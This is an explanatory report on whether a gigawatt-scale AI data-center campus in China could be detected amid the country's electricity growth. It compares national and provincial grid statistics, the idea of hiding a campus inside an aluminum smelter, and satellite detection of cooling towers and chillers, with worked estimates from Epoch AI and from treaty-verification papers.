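# Detecting gigawatt-scale AI data centers against China's electricity grid growth

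## What a gigawatt AI campus is and how its electricity use is recorded

An AI campus is a group of neighboring data-center buildings that run AI chips under one operator. The largest can now power more than a gigawatt of computing equipment, about as much electricity as a large city uses. Most of the known ones are in the United States, where companies, utilities and local governments disclose a good deal about them. China also has an AI industry, and its grid is big enough to supply many such sites and adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year. Whether outsiders could find one or a few gigawatt campuses amid that growth depends partly on how much electricity a campus actually uses and partly on who records it.

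### Power, energy, capacity and load

Power is the rate of energy use. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A campus that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. If it runs continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, it uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, which is 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Conversely, dividing a year's energy use by 8,760 hours gives the average load. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, applies this to Seattle in its explainer *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The city uses about 9 TWh a year, so its average load is roughly 1 GW. A 1 GW site also draws enough power to serve around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

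Load is the power customers draw at a given moment. Installed capacity is the most that power plants could produce at once, which they rarely do. A 1 GW solar farm that averages a fifth of its capacity over a year produces 1.75 TWh, so running a 1 GW campus around the clock would take five such farms and a great deal of storage. Comparing a campus's gigawatts directly with a country's new gigawatts of wind and solar capacity therefore makes the campus look smaller than it is.

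Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, because machines sit idle and need maintenance. At that rate, a campus with a total capacity of 1 GW uses 5.3–7.0 TWh a year.

### What a campus contains

Epoch AI treats a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or operator, and run chips specialized for AI. The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Nearly all of that power becomes heat. Liquid coolant transfers the heat from the chips to water, which carries it outdoors to chillers or cooling towers. The campus connects to the grid through a substation, where transformers step power down from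 transmission voltage. Diesel generators supply power during outages, and some campuses also have batteries and gas turbines.

A "gigawatt campus" can mean a gigawatt of IT power or a gigawatt of total facility power. IT power covers the AI chips, the rest of the servers and the network. Total facility power adds cooling and other overhead. The chips themselves use less than half of the power a site consumes, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. To estimate total facility power, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site.

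Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, shows how quickly such a campus can be built. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that land clearing began next to an existing building in Memphis, Tennessee, at the end of February 2025. By September the site had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. Its IT power reached 239 MW in October, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June 2026. To get power quickly, the company installed gas turbines on a separate property just across the state line in Mississippi. Medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the campus, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

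### The largest campuses now

Epoch AI's ranking from late November 2026 has two sites above a gigawatt of IT power.

| Campus | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (thousand H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770 |
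| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, so the last column gives the number of H100s that would match each site's computing capacity. Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips. Even an exact measurement of a campus's electricity use would therefore leave a wide range of possible computing capacities.

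These are estimates of capacity. Under Epoch's default multipliers, Colossus 2 could draw about 1.7 GW and New Carlisle about 1.2 GW. At 60–80% use, the average load would be 1.0–1.4 GW at Colossus 2 and 0.75–1.0 GW at New Carlisle, so Colossus 2 probably averages more than a gigawatt, while New Carlisle may not. The uncertainty is wide. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that an IT power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That ranking, dated November 6, still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

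Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. If the power record kept doubling every ten months, it would grow from today's 1,246 MW to about 2,500 MW around October 2027. Known construction is slightly behind that pace. The largest planned site in the November 6 ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028.

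Outside the United States, the known sites are much smaller. The largest in Epoch AI's late-November data is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, at 473 MW. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But the database covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and most of its entries are American. Epoch AI finds many of its sites through news reports, company announcements and permits. A Chinese campus that produced none of these could easily be missing, so the lack of a gigawatt Chinese site in the database is weak evidence that none exists.

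### From the power plant to the meter

Electricity is measured at four points on its way to a campus. Outsiders see only part of the resulting data.

A power plant's operator meters its output and reports its capacity to the government. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, publishes a monthly inventory of generators. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) uses this inventory to report that developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026. Such an inventory can show that a plant exists and how big it is, but not whose computers it powers, because all plants on a shared grid feed a common pool.

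A power plant that serves a single campus is different, because its capacity limits the load it can supply alone. In the United States, gas turbines also need an air-quality permit, which local governments often post online. But the utility's sales figures exclude the plant's output, because the plant sits "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the point where the utility measures its sales. This arrangement is common among the biggest projects. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest proposals from the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all their power off the grid.

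The grid operator continuously measures the flow on the transmission line but generally does not publish readings for individual lines. An outsider can see where the line runs and estimate its voltage, which limits how much power it can carry. Even in the United States, public information about this step can be limited. On November 29, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was getting a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility, for almost 1 GW of additional power. That figure, from the customer, was the only public one for the connection. TVA had not specified the capacity, date or line, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), and its last documented approval was for something above 100 MW.

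At the substation, the utility knows the load on each transformer. Outsiders can count the transformers and estimate their size, which again gives an upper limit on the load. Epoch AI compares such evidence where it can. For Stargate Abilene, it has six sources on power capacity, including company reports and its own cooling and chip models. They give figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

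The customer's meter records the energy the campus takes from the grid, which is the figure an analyst would most like to have. The utility uses it for billing and does not normally publish it. It reaches the public only after statisticians have added it to the readings of thousands or millions of other customers. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) notes that American statistics put data centers in the commercial sector, along with shops and offices. The sector's consumption grew by 2.9% in 2025, and EIA expects another 3.7% in 2026. These figures show growth across the sector but give little indication of where it is happening.

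EIA has been trying to collect data from individual sites. In 2024 it began surveying cryptocurrency miners under emergency authority but stopped after two companies sued, as Laila Kearney reported for Reuters. In March 2026 EIA (2026) began voluntary pilot surveys, for which it had identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The surveys ask about annual electricity consumption and on-site generation, and the head of EIA called them a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey. The agency proposed that national survey on November 27, to start in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data center of 1 MW or more, replace estimates with facility-level data and have 1,400 filers. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal that utilities report customers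 of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. With these measures, a government office would hold a figure for each campus, but the public might not see it.

State-owned grid companies read most of China's electricity meters. The National Energy Administration publishes national totals by broad sector, and a category called internet data services covers part of the country's data-center consumption. To find a campus in Chinese electricity data, an outsider has to look for its effect on a total.

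### Signal and noise

The signal is the change a campus would cause in a data series, such as a province's monthly electricity consumption. The noise is the variation in that series that the analyst cannot explain. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. When the ratio is well below one, the campus's effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. At three or more, chance is a poor explanation for the change, but another large electricity user, such as a new steel mill, could still have caused it.

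How easily a campus can be detected depends on the ratio of its load to the usual error in predicting the region's load, rather than on the size of the grid. Consider a campus that adds 0.7 GW of average load to either of two hypothetical regions. The first region has a load of 50 GW, which an analyst who allows for weather, holidays and economic growth can usually predict to within 0.35 GW, so the ratio is two. The second has a load of only 5 GW, but a few aluminum smelters dominate it and cut or restart production without notice. Predictions there typically miss by 0.7 GW, which lowers the ratio to one and makes the campus harder to detect, even though the grid is smaller.

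The same goes for growth. If a grid's load rose by exactly the amount its planners had announced, that growth would add no noise, however large it was. Big, fast-growing systems do tend to have bigger unexplained swings, since a small percentage error on a large load is still a lot of gigawatts, but the size of those swings has to be measured from the data and can't be inferred from the total.

A campus can also add less to recorded electricity use than its size suggests. A utility's sales include only power delivered through the grid, so a site that runs entirely on its own turbines may not appear in them. If the 0.7 GW campus starts up on October 1, it adds about 1.5 TWh to that calendar year's total, compared with 6.1 TWh in a full year. When a campus grows in steps over many months, as Colossus 2 did, an analyst may mistake the early steps for ordinary growth in electricity use.

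### Why anyone looks

Governments and researchers search for such sites most often to estimate how much AI computing a rival has, as Epoch AI was doing at Horinger. A government may also want early warning of a crash program, a sudden and possibly secret effort to build far more capacity than a country has announced. And if states ever agreed to limit large AI projects, each would need some way to check that the others were complying. That check might fail if it missed a single campus, while an estimate of national capacity can still be useful if it misses one.

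There are three views on how hard it would be to find a gigawatt AI campus in China. The first is that the country adds so much generation and demand each year that one more gigawatt would not be noticeable in the total. The second is that a campus is visible wherever it stands, because satellite images show its buildings and cooling equipment regardless of what the electricity statistics contain. Epoch AI leans toward this view, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes several organizations' interest in the method. The third is that large buildings are easy to find, but it is hard to tell which of them run AI chips, how many chips they run, and for whom.

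## The view that China's grid growth hides a large campus

The first view is that one more gigawatt of demand would go unnoticed because China uses more electricity than any other country and its use grows by hundreds of terawatt-hours a year.

The clearest statement of this view comes from Dylan Patel, who runs the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he didn't think outsiders would notice if China built the world's biggest AI data center. With so many factories going up, he said, "a gigawatt is actually like a drop in the bucket". He also thought China could build a gigawatt site in about six months, for example near the Three Gorges Dam, where Bitcoin miners had at one point drawn an estimated 10 GW.

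Two 2026 papers on verifying AI agreements support parts of this view. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that a state could disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building more easily than it could build one underwater. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that the size of an electrical load alone does not identify an AI site, but they also think that even a site far smaller than a gigawatt would be difficult to conceal.

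None of these sources works through the grid statistics. Patel was speaking off the cuff and called his own comparison with Europe "some absurd statistic". The calculations below apply official Chinese figures to his claim and are not his.

### A gigawatt against the national totals

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including 311 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*. The 543 GW is more than six times what American developers planned to add in 2026. China's total capacity was 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, according to National Energy Administration (NEA) data reported by Anika Patel (2026) in *China Briefing 5 February 2026*.

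Capacity additions then slowed. Mercom India's *China's Solar Capacity Tops 1.27 TW but Capacity Additions Drop 66%* reports 158.7 GW for the first half of 2026, down from an average of about 270 GW per half-year in 2025. Solar accounts for most of the drop. Even with this slowdown, the China Electricity Council (CEC), the power industry's national association, now expects China to add more than 350 GW in 2026 and reach a total of about 4,300 GW by the end of the year, according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026).

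Consumption is the more useful total because a campus consumes electricity. China used 10,368.2 TWh in 2025, 5% more than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). That is an average load of 1,184 GW. The increase was about 494 TWh, or 56 GW of average load. The table compares a campus that draws a steady 1 GW with these quantities and three others.

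| Quantity | Size (GW) | 1 GW campus as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, end of 2025 | 3,890 | 0.03% |
| Average load, 2025 | 1,184 | 0.08% |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 | 0.2% |
| Growth in average load, 2025 | 56 | 1.8% |
| Rise in record peak load, 2025 to August 2026 | 49 | 2% |
| One percentage point of growth in 2026 | 12 | 8% |
| Fall in household load, October 2025 to October 2026 | 10 | 10% |

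Full load flatters the campus. If it used 60–80% of its capacity, as Epoch AI estimates for large AI sites, it would account for 0.05–0.07% of national consumption and 1.1–1.4% of the year's growth. (The first share would be more than twice as large in the United States, which uses less than half as much electricity.)

Even at full load, a campus would raise the national growth rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The NEA states that rate to one decimal place, so rounding could hide the whole campus. The NEA also publishes the underlying totals to the nearest 0.1 TWh, which a campus at full load uses in about four days. Those totals are precise enough, but it is difficult to know what they would have been without the campus.

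Patel goes further, saying that 10 GW is "not an absurd amount of power" for China either. His argument is weaker at that size because a steady 10 GW would use 87.6 TWh a year, nearly 18% of all the growth in 2025, and economists who follow Chinese demand would want to know what was using it.

### Forecast errors and weather

The case for this view depends more on how far Chinese electricity demand differs from predictions than on total demand, and demand in 2026 has strengthened that case.

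On July 14, with half the year already over, the CEC forecast annual consumption growth of 5–6%. One percentage point of growth is about 104 TWh, or 12 GW of average load, so the two ends of the forecast differed by the load of a dozen gigawatt campuses. Consumption had grown by 5.3% in the first six months, as 新华社's *全国用电负荷入夏以来第四次创历史新高* (2026) reported, so the forecast looked likely to hold.

By October 29 the CEC had cut its full-year growth forecast to 4–4.5%, according to 林 (2026), in *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉*. This lowered the midpoint by 1.25 percentage points, or about 15 GW. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) then gave growth of 3.7% for the first ten months. Consumption in November and December would have to rise by about 11% for full-year growth to reach even 5%.

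The slowdown came in the third quarter, when growth fell to 1.6% from 5.5% in the second, 林 reported. The CEC blamed a high starting point in 2025, a cooler summer in eastern and central China, several typhoons and slower demand from heavy industry.

Weather can change a month's electricity demand by much more than a large campus would. 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), the NEA's monthly release under its Chinese name, reports that households used 108.1 TWh in October 2026, 6.4% less than a year earlier. The agency attributes the drop to the absence of a heat wave like the one that covered much of eastern and central China in October 2025. The drop was about 7.4 TWh. A 1 GW campus at full load uses 0.74 TWh in October, so the milder weather reduced demand by about as much as ten such campuses would have added.

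Summer has a similar effect on peak load, the highest demand at any one moment. The record for 2025 was 1,508 GW. 王 (2026) reported in *国家能源局：今年迎峰度夏电力供应总体有保障* that the peak had reached 1,553 GW by late July 2026, and that an NEA official said lasting, widespread heat could push it to around 1,600 GW. On August 7 it reached 1,557 GW, still 43 GW below the official's hot-weather figure. That record beat the previous one by 4.8 GW, as much as several campuses would use, and 新华社 named hot weather as the direct cause. Changes in summer peak load would therefore mostly reflect air conditioning rather than a new campus.

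These comparisons overstate the noise, though, because an analyst looking back in December would know August's weather, which a forecaster in July could not. None of the published figures shows how much error would remain after correcting for temperature, holidays and industrial output.

For a steady 1 GW load to be three times the usual size of that error, the error could be no more than 0.33 GW, or 0.03% of China's average load. In October the analyst would have to estimate the effect of the weather on households to within about 3%, and then make no mistakes about factories, shops or farms. Averaging over a year helps somewhat, because a campus runs every month while random monthly errors partly cancel. If the errors in twelve months were independent, each could be as large as 1.15 GW, or 0.1% of the load. But a slump in steel or a boom in electric cars lasts for many months, so the errors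 cancel less and can be confused with the steady load of a campus.

No one is likely to predict a national economy's electricity use that accurately. The first view is therefore right about the national total, and would be right even if China's grid stopped growing. Totals for a single city or sector may be more useful, because a gigawatt is a much larger share of them.

### Why new capacity is a poor yardstick

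The 543 GW of added capacity is the most impressive figure in the case for this view, but it is the weakest evidence because it makes a campus look almost ten times smaller than it should. A 1 GW campus is about 1/543 of the added capacity, but 1/56 of the growth in average load.

Much of the difference comes from solar and wind. They made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 21.8% of that year's electricity, according to the CEC's annual report, which Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* carries in a machine translation that gets the council's name wrong. Wind and solar output came to about 2,300 TWh, an average of 263 GW. Since their combined capacity grew from roughly 1,400 to 1,840 GW during the year, they ran at about 16% of their rated capacity. *7月全国用电负荷三创历史新高，高温“烤”验电力保供* (郭, 2026) gives 1,951 GW of wind and solar capacity at the end of June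 2026 and 1,250 TWh of output over the first half of the year, which works out at about 15%.

China's power fleet as a whole has spare capacity. In the first ten months of 2026, the average plant produced as much as it would in 2,406 hours at full power, out of 7,296 hours in the period, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). The fleet therefore ran at about a third of its capacity. The average was 214 hours lower than a year earlier because capacity had grown by 10.9% and demand by much less.

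The CEC report also shows that generation rose by only 488.4 TWh in 2025, an average of 56 GW, although China built roughly ten times that much capacity that year. Some of the new plants ran for only the last weeks of the year, and others replaced generation from coal plants.

A more basic problem is that a new solar farm adds generation, not consumption, so it does not make demand any harder to predict. Capacity additions and demand moved separately in 2026. In the first half, additions slowed sharply while consumption grew at its usual rate. In the third quarter, consumption almost stopped growing while builders added about another 90 GW. The slowdown in additions did not make a campus easier to find in the demand figures, and the slowdown in consumption made it considerably harder.

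New capacity also helps a secretive builder avoid putting up a new power plant that outsiders could link to the site. Where power is short, as in much of the United States, a developer may have to put turbines next to the campus, where outsiders can easily find them. A country with plenty of spare generation can supply a gigawatt from existing plants, and ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power over very long distances, give the builder a wide choice of provinces. This is a better argument for the first view than comparing the campus's gigawatts with the grid's, but spare power does not hide the buildings.

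### Computing behind an existing industrial connection

Patel's second argument would work even if the grid were small and perfectly predictable. He said that China has an aluminum mill, perhaps the largest in the world, that uses more than 5 GW. If the mill stopped making aluminum and "started making AI there", he doubted that outsiders could tell. He added that China could replace the lost metal by opening ten other mills.

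A smelter passes current through long rows of cells day and night, so its load is very large and nearly flat, much like that of an AI campus. It already has transmission lines, a substation and a supply contract. If the operator shut down a gigawatt's worth of cells, replaced the equipment that supplied them with direct current, filled the halls with racks of AI chips and kept buying the same amount of electricity, neither the site's metered consumption nor the provincial total would change. The sector statistics would also stay the same, because the utility would still bill the customer as a smelter. More detailed statistics would not reveal the switch, and access to the meter would help only if someone noticed a difference in the hourly pattern.

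Koopmanschap and Barten partly support this view. They point out that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants all draw power continuously, so a steady load could belong to any of them. But they are discussing a load of about 10 MW. Many industrial sites use that much, but a disguised gigawatt campus would have to pass for one of the far fewer sites that use a hundred times as much.

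The most direct reply comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they observe that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve aluminum smelters. A builder could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible from above. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center.

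A power line into a smelter shows only that the site uses a lot of power, which was already known. Inspectors could settle the matter in an afternoon, but they would need an agreement that let them in, and outsiders have no such right today. The disguise does limit the places to look, however. A campus inside a smelter has to be at one of the country's large smelters, whose locations are known, while a new campus could be almost anywhere with a strong grid connection.

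The most obvious way for an outsider to tell a converted smelter from a working one is by its cooling equipment. Smelting cells run extremely hot and lose their heat to the air rising through the building. Chips fail at temperatures too low to keep the metal molten, so they need chillers or cooling towers, and a smelter has far fewer of these. A one-gigawatt data center would need around 600 chillers at the ratio of chillers to power that Colossus 2 had in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings.

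The factory's output could also reveal the diversion. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 13 to 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that diverts a gigawatt for a year makes about 650,000 fewer tonnes of metal. It also receives less raw material and ships less to customers. Patel argues that other mills would make up the difference, but they would need a gigawatt of their own, so national consumption would rise by the amount the swap was supposed to conceal. That rise would at least have an innocent explanation, because an inspector who visited the new load would find a real aluminum mill.

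A builder could hide a campus better at a smelter that had already closed for commercial reasons, since its customers would have found other suppliers. Such sites may be getting easier to find. China's four big energy-intensive industries used 0.8% less electricity in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to a CEC official quoted by 周 (2026) in *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%*. But the site's load would return while its output did not. Anyone with both figures would notice, though outsiders rarely have them for a single plant.

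*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* presents disguise as more feasible. It argues that equipment can arrive at an industrial site in ordinary shipments, that workers coming and going would not seem unusual, and that construction would attract little attention. But it is comparing the industrial site with a data center on the seabed, which needs ships and marine crews, and almost any site on land would be less conspicuous than that.

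A gigawatt campus's size would also make it harder to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if a state were actively hiding its sites, nobody could rule out hidden facilities with the computing capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They consider the upper end difficult to conceal but warn that they know little about active concealment. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. A gigawatt campus using H100s would have nearly eight times the computing capacity of the largest site in that range.

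Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility that a state could generate the power in secret, and note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. That might be enough for a campus of 100,000 H100s. A gigawatt campus would need several such reactors and a site for them, so its builder would probably be better off using the smelter.

The industrial disguise therefore works very well against electricity data but much less well against a person who looks at the site. Patel's argument holds only if both kinds of search fail, and his reasons mainly concern electricity data.

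### The "dark compute" claim

In 2026 some commentators suggested that China was already hiding a large amount of computing. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a story from the South China Morning Post, reported a new figure from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The figure was more than 6,000 times the Chinese total in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The story said some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of computing.

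The two figures measure different kinds of calculation. The Top500 tests machines on high-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. The ministry counts the lower-precision operations that AI uses, and a chip can do many more of those per second. The Star reports that the ministry's 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard.

The adjusted figure is still some 400 to 700 times larger than the total for China's machines on the list, which a ratio of 6,000 implies is about 0.31 exaflops. But the list covers only supercomputers whose owners choose to enter them, and Jack Dongarra, one of its founders, says that China stopped submitting its most advanced machines as tensions with the United States grew. The ministry's figure is meant to cover the whole country, so the difference in coverage could explain most of the remaining gap. "Dark" is also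 an odd word for this computing capacity, because a government ministry has just announced its size.

The figure looks less dramatic when converted to chips. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, a common convention for AI computing, 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100s, while Colossus 2 alone has the computing capacity of nearly 1.5 million. The total does not show how much computing any one place has, but the ministry's vice-minister described a network spread over national, local and edge centers (small sites close to users). A gigawatt campus would need about 770,000 H100-class chips, or two-fifths of the reported total. China could have such a campus only if its computing is more concentrated than the vice-minister's description suggests, or if the ministry left the campus out of its count.

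## The view that a gigawatt campus can be seen wherever it is built

People who expect outsiders to find a gigawatt campus start with its heat, because removing it takes a great deal of outdoor equipment. The campus also needs land, large buildings, a substation and usually backup power. A satellite can photograph all of these in Inner Mongolia equally well whether the region's electricity use grew by 1% that year or by 15%. If that is right, it hardly matters that a gigawatt is small compared with China's grid growth, because outsiders don't have to find the campus in electricity data.

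Dylan Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, now tracks China this way. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes the firm's model, which tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centers building by building, with a total capacity of over 24 GW. The model might still miss chips installed in a smelter, but it fits poorly with the doubts Patel expressed in 2024.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also proposes looking for undeclared data centers in visible and infrared images. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite photographs to check what governments report about their nuclear activities. A country can take such photographs without permission, although a treaty could add a promise not to interfere with them, as the START nuclear arms treaties did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)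 considers images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

Most of the doubts in this literature concern small sites. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, and no satellite could find one that small. A gigawatt campus has nearly 50,000 times that capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four below that size. They caution that this is a single study and that it did not include sites whose owners were trying to hide them.

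*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes a more skeptical position and recommends tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. Its main objection is that a state could spread one AI training run over many clusters of 5,000 chips, each drawing only about 6 MW. But it calls 100,000 H100s in one data center "a large and likely detectable quantity". Splitting a gigawatt into 6 MW clusters would take about 170 sites, so the objection applies to dispersed clusters rather than to a single gigawatt campus.

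### What analysts look for

Epoch AI identifies AI data centers by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* describes how heat reaches the outdoor equipment in an air-cooled building. Fans in the servers blow hot air into the hall, and indoor cooling units transfer its heat to cold water. Separate loops of liquid then carry the heat to chillers, which work like large refrigerators, and cooling towers, which evaporate some of their water to cool the rest.

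The table draws on Epoch AI and on a study of satellite images that the Federation of American Scientists published.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What it can be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Large building with a flat, pale roof | 10 m for the outline, 50 cm for details | Warehouse or factory |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | Cooling towers at a factory |
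| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer | Generators or storage containers |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in rows along the hall, without fans | 50 cm | Chillers or storage containers |
| Substation | Gray lot with steel frames and transformers, or a plain building with cables coming out | 50 cm | A neighboring site's substation |

Resolution here means the width of ground that one pixel covers. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Epoch AI used them to measure the land area of three large American campuses. But a cooling fan is smaller than a Sentinel-2 pixel. In a commercial image with 30 cm pixels, a large cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across is about 18 pixels wide. The fans on a chiller are only about a meter across, or three pixels, so counting them requires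 the sharpest images on sale.

A warehouse can have the same kind of roof as a data hall. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests checking the edges of the building, since one with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Factories are harder to rule out because many have substations and some have cooling towers, but few keep enough generators to run the whole site during a power cut. A chip factory is probably the closest match, as it has heavy cooling and some backup power.

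A gigawatt campus in China might not show all three features clearly. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, with only the cables showing. It also finds that backup generator capacity can be well below a site's peak power, which is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. A builder who wanted to avoid attention could leave out the generators and accept that the machines would stop whenever the grid failed. Cooling equipment is much harder to do without, and it also gives the best estimate of a site's size.

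### How cooling equipment gives an estimate of power

Epoch AI counts the cooling units in an image and estimates how much heat each one can remove. Manufacturers publish specifications for their products, and Epoch AI used hundreds of these to work out how cooling capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers. Two formulas then convert cooling capacity into power:

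IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the multiplier that Epoch AI usually sets at 1.2 or 1.4.

The model can be checked against a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, because a permit gives the building's actual cooling capacity. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

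Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the Omaha building could therefore have 175 to 210 MW of IT power and 210 to 253 MW of total power. A campus that gave off a gigawatt of heat would need about 33 towers of the same kind.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases it can compare the model only with a second estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's results are between 77% and 118% of that reference value. The results agree partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the reference data. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

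Epoch AI's overall margin of error is a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, so its estimate for a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power would usually fall between about 710 and 1,400 MW. That range is wide for adding up a country's computing capacity, but it matters less for finding out whether a gigawatt campus exists, because an estimate that was too low by half would still indicate a 500 MW data center.

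Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. That estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size, which revealed the mistake. A similar mistake that produced a plausible estimate would be harder to catch.

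### Two campuses in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI has used these methods to reconstruct the history of two Chinese campuses, neither yet close to a gigawatt. The larger by IT power, in the city of Ulanqab, belongs to VNET, a Chinese data-center company. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* dates the start of land clearing to late March 2024. VNET announced a signing ceremony with the city government at about the same time.

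On February 5, 2025, a satellite image showed five buildings under construction. Their chillers were in place, but none had a complete roof. Builders finished the structure of Building 1 in April, and Epoch AI assumes that fitting it out took another three months. On that assumption, the building began operating on July 1 with 38 MW of IT power. By August, work had started on nine buildings. On the same assumption, Buildings 2 and 5 began operating in November and added 133 MW. Building 4 followed in December with 50 MW, which brought the campus to its current 221 MW.

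Construction has since been slower in the western part of the campus. In May 2026, Building 9 had all its chillers and lacked only its roof. Epoch AI expects the nine buildings to reach 700 MW of IT power in late 2027 or early 2028. At a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power would be 980 MW, so Ulanqab may become a gigawatt campus by that measure.

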